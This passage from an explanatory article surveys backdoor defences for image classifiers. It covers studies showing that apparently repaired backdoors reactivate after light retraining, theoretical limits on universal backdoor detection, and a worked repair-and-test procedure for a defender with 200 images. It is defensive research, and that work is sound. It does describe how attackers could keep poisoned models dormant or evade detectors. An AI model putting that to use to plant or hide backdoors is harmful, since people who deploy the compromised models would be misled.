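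### Backdoors that return after repair

Even a measured ASR near zero doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024; a different team from CROW's) repaired backdoored models, then briefly retrained them on a small dataset in which a handful of images contained the trigger. They used so few triggered images that a model with no previous backdoor hardly learned the trigger.

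As a second comparison, they made an "exact" repair by fine-tuning on images with the real trigger and correct labels. The table averages their results over four attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

| Model | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact repair | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
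| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF, which reconstructs triggers | 1.5% | 92.1% |

All five ordinary repairs would pass the usual test, and ASR alone could not distinguish them from the exact repair. Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors in repaired models by altering only the triggered inputs, which raised the ASR by an average of 66 points. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) likewise found dormant backdoors in repaired models whose ASR was near zero.

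This matters particularly to people who download a model, repair it and then fine-tune it for their own task. A few triggered samples in the new data could restore a backdoor they thought they had removed. They therefore need to check the source of any later training data as carefully as the source of the clean set.

Min and colleagues propose Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), a repair that uses reconstructed triggers and pushes the model's weights further from their backdoored values. In the same CIFAR-10 test, the average ASR with PAM was 2.2% before retraining and 4.6% afterwards. The paper reports an average below 4.5% after retraining on all three datasets, but its table shows 7.5% for Tiny ImageNet.

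PAM also has a setting for how far to push the weights. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Min and colleagues used different values for different attacks, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do that. They suggest choosing a value that keeps clean accuracy above a minimum such as 92%. With 100 test images, a measured accuracy of 92% is compatible with a true accuracy from 85% to 96%, so a defender with little data could not enforce that minimum reliably.

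### Theoretical limits on detection

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) examines whether one detector could work against every attack. In its setting, an attacker either leaves a training set alone or replaces some of its samples with backdoored ones. The detector receives the trained model and some clean samples, and must decide which happened. The two cases are equally likely, so guessing is wrong half the time.

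The proof gives the detector two large advantages: it can see the entire training set, and it knows the exact probability distribution of clean samples. The proof also assumes that clean and backdoored samples have very different distributions. The overlap between them is at most β, where 0 means no overlap and 1 allows them to be identical. If a detector must have an error rate of at most α for every pair of distributions that meets this condition, the number of training samples N has to be at least about

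$$\sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\log\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

where |𝒳| is the very large number of different samples that could exist. For an error rate of 10% and an overlap of 0.001, Pichler and colleagues calculate that N must be at least 10⁹⁴² for MNIST and 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the bound is only about 60 samples. If infinitely many samples are possible, every detector does no better than guessing against at least one attack.

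An attacker could draw the poisoned samples from a small, secret subset of normal-looking inputs, so that only repeated samples would reveal the attack. As with shared birthdays, repeats become likely when the number of samples approaches the square root of the number of possibilities, which is enormous for images.

The number of clean samples does not appear in the bound, so collecting more of them cannot produce a universal detector. But the result concerns the worst case over all distributions, including ones that look nothing like photographs, and Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in specific settings. They conclude that a detector must make assumptions about the data or the attack, and that its designers should expect attackers to adapt to it. A defender should therefore check which attacks a detector assumes before relying on a negative result.

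Pichler and colleagues also criticise almost all the work they examined for testing defences only on backdoored models, without reporting how often a defence raises a false alarm on a clean one. Abad and colleagues found that most papers do not discuss what a defence does to a clean model. *TARE* measures this effect for repairs, using a never-poisoned twin.

### A worked case with 200 labelled images

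Suppose someone has downloaded a ten-class image classifier with an advertised accuracy of 90%. They have its weights and have collected 200 labelled images themselves, 20 per class. They decide in advance that they can accept a drop in accuracy of up to 10 percentage points.

A reasonable split is 100 images for repair and 100 for testing, with ten per class in each set. In Chai and Chen's CIFAR-10 experiments, cutting AWM's repair set from 200 images to 100 lowered accuracy by about one point, but cutting it to 50 lowered accuracy by another 4.5 points. Keeping only 50 images for testing would widen the confidence interval around 90% accuracy from about ±6 points to ±8.

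AWM is the best-supported choice at this size, since I-BAU and plain fine-tuning mostly failed to remove backdoors with so few images. But AWM's results come from its developers, and Abad and colleagues did not test it.

The defender could then proceed as follows:

1. Run the original model on the test images and record which ones it gets right. Stop if the score is far below 90, because the images probably come from a different source and the repair may do more damage than expected.
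2. Use the repair images to search for a trigger for each class, and save any suspiciously small pattern.
3. Repair the model with AWM at its published settings, without using the test images.
4. Test the repaired model on the same 100 test images. Reject it if the 95% interval for the change includes a loss of more than 10 points.
5. Search for triggers again. If a saved pattern still works or a new suspicious one appears, go back to the original model, repair it once more with stronger settings, and repeat the checks.
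6. Stop after the second attempt. If that model fails either check, do not use it.

If six test images become wrong and two become right, the interval runs from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 1.5, and the model passes step 4. It would fail with one more newly wrong image. A 5-point limit would be too strict for a test set this small, because a repair that made four images wrong and four right would fail despite having no net loss.

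The limit of two attempts matters because each new attempt gives a bad repair another chance to pass by luck. A model whose true loss is exactly 10 points has about a 2.5% chance of passing step 4, and two independent attempts would raise that to about 5%.

A model that passes may still contain a dormant backdoor or one that the trigger search cannot find, so the defender should not use it where a single planted error could cause serious harm. Repeating the repair with all 200 images might add about another point of accuracy, but it would produce a different model and leave no unused images to test it.
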